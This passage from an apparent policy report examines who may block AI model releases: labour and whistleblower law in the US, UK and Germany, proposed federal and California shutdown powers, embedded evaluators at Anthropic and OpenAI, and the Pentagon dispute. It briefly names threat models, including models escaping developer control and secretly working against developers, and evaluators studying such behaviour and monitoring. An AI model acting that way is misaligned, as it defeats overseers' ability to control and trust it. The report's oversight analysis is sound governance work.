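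DeepMind's staff could follow that suggestion by demanding a clause that lets them refuse military work. A later case, decided in 2003, supports them. Teachers had refused to teach a disruptive pupil whom an appeal panel had sent back to their school, and the employer argued that a dispute over one instruction was not about their terms of employment. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected this argument because the dispute was about the job the teachers had to do, according to the law firm Thompsons' summary, *P v NASUWT*. An engineer who refuses to adapt Gemini for a military customer is likewise in a dispute about her job.

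The union would still have to show that the clause was its main aim. A 1982 law, passed after *Hearn*, narrowed the definition of a trade dispute to its present wording. Soon afterwards, telephone engineers took action against the liberalisation of their industry and said they feared for their jobs. Brightmine's *Mercury Communications Ltd v Scott-Garner* (1983) reports that the Court of Appeal examined the union's letters and documents and concluded that the union was probably acting mainly out of political opposition to government policy. A court could examine the DeepMind campaign's statements in the same way, and their first demand is an end to military use. The demands that attract the most public support could therefore make a strike harder to defend in court.

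A political background does not necessarily make a strike unlawful. In Westminster council's dispute with the union Unison, staff opposed being transferred to a private company. The Law Gazette reports that the court accepted this as a trade dispute because the transfer would greatly affect their terms of employment. A strike against moving DeepMind engineers to a new defence subsidiary would have a similar justification.

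A strike to overturn a safety board's decision would be harder to defend legally. If the board approved a model for launch and staff struck only because they thought it endangered the public, they would probably have no trade dispute. They would have a better case if management ordered them to remove safeguards and they refused, because the dispute would be about their duties.

### Works councils and employee seats in Germany and the EU

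Employees in Germany can elect a works council at any workplace with at least five permanent staff who are eligible to vote. Its rights range from receiving information to withholding consent, depending on the subject. These rights also apply at the German offices of foreign companies, so an American developer with staff in Munich could have to deal with a works council.

German employees normally have only a right to information about a public launch. Companies with more than 100 permanent employees must inform an economic committee, appointed by the works council, about business matters such as production plans. The committee can discuss a launch with management but cannot stop it, and the company may withhold information that would endanger its trade secrets.

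The works council has a right to be consulted when a release leads to major changes at work. A developer that gives most of its German support team's work to a model must inform the council in good time and try to agree with it on how to carry out the change. The council usually cannot prevent job losses, but it can often force the developer to compensate the people affected.

Consent rights cover a few subjects. A company needs the works council's agreement to order temporary overtime for a launch, or to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. An internal deployment that records every engineer's prompts and working speed would normally count as such technology. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation panel with a neutral chair decides.

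Whether the monitoring rule applies depends on what the employer can see. In January 2024, the Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting its staff use ChatGPT through personal accounts in their web browsers. The company had no access to the accounts, so it could not use them to monitor anyone. A developer would usually be able to see how staff use its own internal model, because it needs logs to detect misuse and misbehaviour by the model.

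A works council could therefore delay an internal deployment that a safety board had approved, to protect employees' privacy rather than because the model might help someone build a weapon. A conciliation panel could set the terms on which employees use the model, but it could not force the company to introduce a model that the board had refused. The board would keep its veto, but its approval would no longer be enough for internal deployment.

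German employees also have seats on supervisory boards, which can require their own consent to a release. Employees elect a third of the members at companies with more than 500 employees in Germany and half at those with more than 2,000. When a board with equally divided seats is tied, the chair, whom the shareholders' side can choose, has a second vote. Employee representatives on these boards therefore cannot block a release alone, but they can if one shareholder representative votes with them.

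A German company cannot abolish the employee seats on its supervisory board by creating a separate safety board. An American developer's German subsidiary might also need such seats, but they would not give employees a vote at the parent company, where executives usually decide on releases.

EU law sets a lower minimum. A 2002 directive covers companies with at least 50 employees or workplaces with at least 20, depending on the country. Employers must inform employee representatives about the company's likely development and consult them before decisions that could substantially change how people work. Larger multinational companies may also need a European Works Council for matters that affect staff in more than one country. In a consultation, management must listen to the representatives and respond to them, but it can then go ahead.

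The table shows how these rules would apply to different release decisions if staff had a recognised union or works council.

| Decision | United States | United Kingdom | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launching a model publicly | No duty to bargain | No duty to negotiate | Information for the economic committee |
| Requiring overtime before a launch | Bargaining | Negotiation | Works council's consent |
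| Using an internal model that records employees' work | Probably bargaining | Only if it affects pay, hours or holidays | Works council's consent |
| Replacing a large team with an internal model | Bargaining over effects, and possibly over the decision | Consultation on redundancies | Consultation, and often compensation |
| Selling access to a military | No duty to bargain | No duty to negotiate | Information for the economic committee |

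### Legal protection for reporting a danger

Employees without a vote on a release can still warn those who decide. In the United States, their legal protection for raising concerns depends on where they work, what they do and whom they tell. California's SB 53 protects frontier developers' employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer must not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

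SB 53 leaves two gaps in whistleblower protection that matter for a safety board. It covers only employees responsible for managing risk, which may exclude a product engineer who discovers a dangerous flaw. It also protects reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities, managers with authority over the employee, and certain colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem, but an independent safety board does not clearly belong to any of these groups. Other Californian law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law, but releasing a dangerous model may be legal. A federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers was introduced in 2025 but is not known to have passed.

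British law is better suited to reports about models. It protects a worker who reasonably believes that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show that someone's health or safety is in danger, even if nobody has broken the law. If an employer authorises staff to report to an outside body, the law treats those reports as made to the employer, and such reports are the easiest to protect. A developer could give its staff this protection by naming the safety board in its whistleblowing policy.

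British law also overrides any contract clause that would prevent a protected disclosure, but such clauses can still frighten people into silence. In October 2026, Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had resigned over the company's military work, revealed that its contracts banned staff for life from criticising it. Google then assured staff that it would not enforce the ban against former employees and removed the lifelong restriction from new contracts, according to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde*, which draws on a Washington Post investigation. Current employees want the restriction removed from their contracts too, because an assurance gives them less legal security than a change in the wording.

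The EU's whistleblower directive protects employees and contractors who report breaches of many EU laws, and the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act itself. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. An evaluator who found a failed safeguard on 20 May might wait until August for an answer about a model launched on 1 June. She could go directly to a public authority instead, but a safety board that can stop the launch needs a much shorter deadline.

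### The right to refuse work

Reporting a danger does not necessarily entitle an employee to stop working on the model. American safety rules sometimes let workers refuse a task if they reasonably fear death or serious injury and have no time to get help from the authorities. The Supreme Court upheld this right in *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), but the right covers only danger to the workers themselves. California also protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity. Neither rule would help an engineer who believes a lawful release could endanger strangers.

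British law extends further, at least in theory. It protects employees who take appropriate steps to protect themselves "or other persons" from a danger they reasonably believe is serious and imminent. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a chef refused to cook chicken he considered unfit to eat, and an appeal tribunal held that "other persons" could include members of the public. An AI engineer could cite the case if she refused to launch a model with a known, dangerous flaw. She would find it much harder to show that the danger was imminent if the model was still months from release or would cause harm only if criminals misused it.

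A German case from 1989 closely resembles the DeepMind dispute. Doctors at a pharmaceutical company refused to work on an anti-nausea drug after learning that the company had considered its use by soldiers exposed to radiation in a nuclear war. The Federal Labour Court held that an employer must take a serious conflict of conscience into account when it assigns work. The employee has to explain the conflict, but a court does not decide whether the moral view is correct. The company may still be able to dismiss the employee if it has no other suitable work. The court applied similar reasoning in 2011 to a Muslim supermarket worker who refused to handle alcohol.

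A large AI developer would usually have other projects to offer, so a German engineer who objected to military work would have a fairly strong claim to a transfer. This protects the engineer's conscience but gives her no control over the release, because the company can assign someone else. Refusal could delay a launch only if many people objected or the objectors had rare skills. Steinhorn's sources at DeepMind believe they have such skills and that the company worries about losing people like them.

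### Contract terms that fit both systems

A developer can respect these rights without giving staff a vote on releases. Its agreement with employees should state that only the safety board can approve a release and that an arbitrator in a labour dispute cannot change the board's decision. Otherwise, someone could use a dispute over overtime to overrule the board. The arbitrator could still award back pay, restore someone's job or order the company to negotiate.

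The agreement should also cover how the board's decisions affect staff. Suppose 60 engineers expect a bonus when a model launches on 1 June, and the safety board delays the launch until 31 July. The company could promise to pay the bonus on the original date if the engineers have finished their work. Such a promise is a normal subject for bargaining because it concerns pay, and it would give the engineers less reason to oppose the delay. The same agreement could limit overtime before a launch and offer retraining to people whose jobs an internal model takes over. Negotiations on these terms could continue after the safety board had decided, so that neither side could use them to speed up or hold back a release.

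Staff who refer evidence to the safety board also need legal protection. The contract could name the board's staff as authorised recipients of reports. It should allow reports about lawful but dangerous conduct, which would fill the main gap in California's protection for whistleblowers. In the United States, the safety board should pass complaints about pay or hours to the union or the personnel department, to reduce the risk that the National Labor Relations Board treats the referral system as an unlawful labour organisation.

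A promise not to retaliate is hard to enforce if the employee has to prove why a manager dismissed her. The contract could require the company to prove, for two years after a report, that any dismissal, demotion or pay cut had another cause. An independent arbitrator could keep her on full pay while deciding the case. The protection should cover honest mistakes but not deliberate lies. The company should also remove any clause that bans staff from criticising its safety practices, though it could still prohibit them from publishing trade secrets or instructions for an attack.

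A right to refuse work could follow the German approach. An employee would explain her objection in writing, and the company would offer other work at the same pay if any was available. Managers could not record the refusal as poor performance. If a company tried to launch a model after a safety board had refused its release, employees could decline to help without losing their jobs.

British employers should write these protections into individual employment contracts, because courts presume that a collective agreement is not legally binding unless it says otherwise in writing. In Germany, a developer cannot use a private contract to remove the works council's statutory rights. Its rules should therefore require the safety board's consent for every internal deployment without treating that consent as sufficient, and should leave the works council enough time to give its own consent before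 the planned start.

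## Governments and outside evaluators with a say over release

A company can give a safety board exclusive authority only within the company. A government can forbid a release that the board has approved, and a legislature can make a developer hand over a model that the board has refused to release. As of early December 2026, Congress is not known to have passed a law on who may block an AI model and on what grounds. Federal officials have relied on export controls and informal requests, and California is considering a shutdown power. Outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but they have no known power to stop a release.

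### Federal intervention without a special law

The Commerce Department lifted its June order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after less than three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on releases of these and future models. The agreement gave the government a continuing role in Anthropic's launches without a new statute.

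When the order ended, Anthropic could restore the models but did not have to. If Anthropic had had a safety board with a veto, the board could have insisted on its own review first.

The government also asked OpenAI to delay the full public launch of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI limited the model to a small group of vetted partners. Sam Altman said he did not mind extensive testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". A company can legally decline a request, but a developer that has just seen a rival lose two products may not feel free to refuse.

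Anthropic supports giving government the power to block unsafe deployments, provided that a statute makes the process "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Several proposals would create such a power, and they differ mainly in who would hold it.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give help with certain weapons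 that is not otherwise publicly available, commit acts such as cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control.

Under the bill in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary can issue a provisional order based only on a preliminary judgement that the danger exists, and can skip advance notice if the danger is too close. If the Secretary serves the order on 1 June, the day of a planned launch, the developer has until 11 June to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of receiving the request. The provisional order lapses by 16 July at the latest. To keep the model off the market after that, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it repeatedly by making a new finding each time.

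At the hearing, the Secretary must share the evidence and show that it supports the order. But the Secretary also chooses the hearing officer, so the department that issued the order reviews it. Courts cannot intervene before a final order except on constitutional grounds, so a developer could lose about six weeks of sales before a judge looked at the case. The judge could then set the order aside only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, and not merely because the judge assessed the danger differently.

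Each order would have to describe the source of the danger and the conditions for lifting the restrictions. If the developer could remove the danger, the order would also have to explain how. Anthropic received no such explanation in June. A company that broke an order could face a penalty of $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully directed a violation could go to prison for up to ten years. Members of a safety board would therefore risk prison if they told management to ignore an order.

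The bill would also create an Under Secretary for AI Security, who would oversee much of the technical work. The Secretary would have to consult this official but could act without the official's agreement. The final decision would therefore rest with the Secretary, a cabinet member whom the president can dismiss.

The FRONTIER Act would be the only legal basis on which federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This might not rule out another order like the one in June, because officials could still argue that an export restriction had a different purpose, such as keeping a model away from a foreign army.

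The bill is still a proposal. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could be ready for a vote in December. The bill is not known to have left committee.

### A judge, a ban or a Senate bill

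Anthropic has privately circulated a draft bill that would let a judge decide whether to suspend an AI model. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, which summarises a Politico report, says the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., for the suspension. The danger must be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It must also come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's controls. No other federal agency could halt a model.

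Federal judges are better protected from political pressure than cabinet secretaries, because the president cannot dismiss judges. But judges seldom have the expertise to interpret capability tests. A developer might also publish a model's weights before the hearing unless the court could issue a temporary order within hours.

Anthropic also has an interest in making its own products harder to block. The company told Politico that its draft AI safety bill reflects policies it has openly supported since June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. No member of Congress is known to have introduced the draft.

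Both bills require an imminent danger, a test that suits a hosted model better than published weights. Criminals might need six months to remove a downloaded model's safeguards and plan an attack. Officials could struggle to prove on launch day that the attack was imminent, and by the time they could, nobody could recall the model. A trigger for irreversible releases would need to cover serious harm that is likely to come later.

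The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would leave much less to case-by-case judgement. They announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it later that month, according to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). It has not become law. Their summary, quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that could dominate humans. The bill would also ban systems with certain precursor traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal AI department. A safety board could not approve a banned model, however good its safeguards were. Someone would still have to decide whether a particular model met the definition,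 and developers would probably contest the decision in court.

Opponents have blocked a separate Senate bill for an AI Safety Board. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on another draft. It would legally require AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm (a "duty of care"), let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. That draft is not known to have become law either.

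The political prospects for any federal power are uncertain. Leaders of several AI companies called for a slowdown in September, but President Trump dismissed their calls and described the idea that AI will destroy the world as a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation.

### California's recommendations

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published recommendations from a panel of four experts in November 2026. The recommendations would let state officials order an immediate shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Developers would have to show that they can shut their models down, and would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents. The state would license auditors and consider assigning them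 to companies, so that developers could not choose their own.

A state power that takes effect when a company refuses to act is mainly useful after something has gone wrong, so it would not replace a review before launch. A safety board could reduce the need for that power by ordering a withdrawal before the state did.

These recommendations are not law. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work quickly to enact the shutdown power. The FRONTIER Act could later override parts of such a law, because it would stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. A state shutdown order does not clearly fall into any of these categories, so it might survive while auditor licensing did not.

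| Proposal | Who decides | Trigger | Review | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Department hearing, then federal court | Not known to have left committee |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent danger of over 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The judge rules before any suspension | Not known to be before Congress |
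| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, through a ban | Superintelligence or listed precursor traits | Courts, if a developer contests the ban | Introduced in September, according to Reason; not law |
| California recommendations | State officials | A company refuses to contain a dangerous system | For legislators to decide | Recommendations only |

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Any public authority or safety board would need evidence from inside the companies. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work with a developer's internal systems and often on its premises. Both companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

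Anthropic gave the most access to METR. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The six cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed.

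Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic Risk Report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants outsiders to examine information it cannot release, such as details of its training methods, and give the public their reasoned conclusions.

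The first results come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

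A safety board would not have this problem if its members could read the full report under a duty of confidentiality. They could also act on it, which METR cannot. The rights Anthropic has reportedly given evaluators do not include the power to stop or delay a release.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo is assessing whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR is examining alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some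 findings.

In September Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", but critics say OpenAI has not provided it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an engineer who wanted to report a manager for hiding a failed test would have little privacy.

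OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards yet exist for this kind of work. It expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless it confirms the information independently or obtains a formal statement from OpenAI, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to give a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it weakens the conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Zvi welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but agrees that it falls short of Altman's promise.

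Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues more harshly that a company cannot call an assessment independent if the company controls much of what the assessors see. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the terms the article criticises are real. Its account of an earlier inquiry also shows that access is of limited use without enough time. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices, so they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents. One researcher said the agents' output was often wrong or missing key details.

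The new assessments are longer, but they are not timed to model releases. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, and Apollo's will last four months. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra, so it could release a model before an evaluator finished studying it. The evaluators have no reported right to delay a release. They can warn the company, and later the public, but the Safety and Security Committee would have to require any delay.

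The FRONTIER Act would strengthen evaluators' position by requiring the largest developers to hire a licensed verification organisation and show it unredacted records. The organisation would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case within 72 hours to the Secretary, who could block a release. The organisation still could not block one itself.

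Developers would still choose and pay their verifiers under the bill. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. California's idea of assigning auditors would reduce that pressure. A safety board with its own budget could do the same by hiring evaluators itself.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The June order stopped a company from supplying a model, whereas the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic supply one with fewer restrictions. In negotiations over a $200 million contract, Anthropic insisted on its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. After the talks failed in February 2026, President Trump banned federal agencies from using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label no American company had received before, according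 to The Decoder's *Federal judge blocks Trump's ban on Anthropic AI models*.

In March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked both measures. She found that the government appeared to be punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, as FedScoop's *District court temporarily blocks Anthropic ban, supply-chain risk designation* reports. By then six agencies had ended contracts or stopped using the company's technology. In August a federal court in California found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation.

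The Pentagon had made a parallel designation under a different law, which a federal appeals court upheld by two votes to one on 25 September. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

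The government's argument would apply at least as strongly to a company with a safety board. An army that relies on a model wants to know that nobody will withdraw or change it during an operation. A chief executive can at least promise that, but not if an independent board could order a withdrawal. Officials might therefore treat the board as another supply chain risk.

A developer could reduce this conflict by asking the safety board to approve a military contract before signing it. If the board agreed, the contract could guarantee access to one fixed version of the model for a set period. The board would then have to judge the customer's likely uses in advance, because it could no longer withdraw that version if the customer misused it. If the board refused, the developer would lose the contract and perhaps other government business.

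The Pentagon's designation made it harder for Anthropic to refuse to hand over Claude, but did not force the company to do so. A statute could go further and compel access, and no company charter could override it.

### A public decision-maker or a company body

A public authority has a better claim than a private board to decide how much danger the public should accept, because it can answer to elected politicians. The case for leaving choices about values to those politicians applies here too. A public authority can also apply one rule to every developer. If one company's safety board delays a model by two months, a less careful rival gains two months of sales. Careful companies lose less when a law delays every model with the same dangerous capability. A government can also use secret intelligence, such as a report that a hostile group is waiting for a particular model.

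A company body can usually see the evidence earlier and act on it with less procedure. It could follow a model through training, ask for another test and postpone a launch by a week without proving that 50 people might die. Officials with only emergency powers could not do that. They could ask for the power to approve every release, but then they would need enough experts to review every developer's models, and a slow review would delay useful products across the industry.

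The choice also depends on whether political or commercial pressure is more dangerous. A safety board with secure members and funding has some distance from elections and from the government's interests as a customer. In 2026 the same administration ordered a model offline, negotiated a role in later launches and tried to punish its developer over a contract. A Secretary with the power to block releases could use it to help a favoured company, or could approve a dangerous model because the military wanted it. But a company body is closer to commercial pressure, and voters cannot replace members who give in to that pressure.

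The case for a public decision-maker is strongest for a few extreme dangers that every developer should avoid. Lower risks require more judgement about the particular model, which a company body is better placed to provide.

### How the two powers could work together

The simplest arrangement would let either body refuse a release, and neither could overrule the other's refusal. Suppose again that a developer plans a launch on 1 June, and that the model's safeguards stop most but not all attempts at misuse. Officials probably could not show an imminent catastrophe, so the FRONTIER Act would not let them intervene. The safety board could still delay the launch until 31 July. If the board instead approved the launch, and officials then learned that a terrorist group planned to exploit the remaining weakness, the Secretary could block the launch.

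The company's rules should state that the lack of a government order does not count as approval. Otherwise management could argue that a model is safe enough because the US government has not objected. When the government lifts an order, the model should go back to the safety board, which can check whether the repairs worked or created new problems.

The government and the safety board should both receive the evaluators' full reports on the same day. The FRONTIER Act already provides for simultaneous reports to the government and the developer, and a charter could require management to pass them to the safety board immediately. Shared evidence would prevent management from telling the two bodies different things. But a mistake by one evaluator could then mislead both, so the safety board should pay for some tests of its own.

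A refusal by the safety board can also alert the government to risks from other companies' models. If the board blocks a model because it helps people make biological weapons, rivals may be close to releasing models with the same ability. The board could notify the Commerce Department within 72 hours, the deadline the FRONTIER Act sets for verifiers. Officials could then examine the rivals' models, which the board has no power to do. This would partly protect a careful company from losing its market to a careless one.

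The rules also need to cover cases where a lawful order requires the company to provide access that the board has refused. The company would have to comply unless a court suspended the order. But the charter could require management to ask a court to review the order, limit access to what the order requires, and tell the public about it where the law allows. The board would keep its veto over access for every other customer, so that one compulsory sale did not lead to a general release.

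Governments can also strengthen a private board without making release decisions themselves. California and Delaware did this when they secured OpenAI's promises about its Safety and Security Committee. A statute could require every large developer to have a board with a veto, protected members and full access to test results. Competitors would then face the same rule, although their boards might still decide differently about similar models. The law would need a common minimum standard for the most serious dangers, or developers could compete by appointing more lenient boards.
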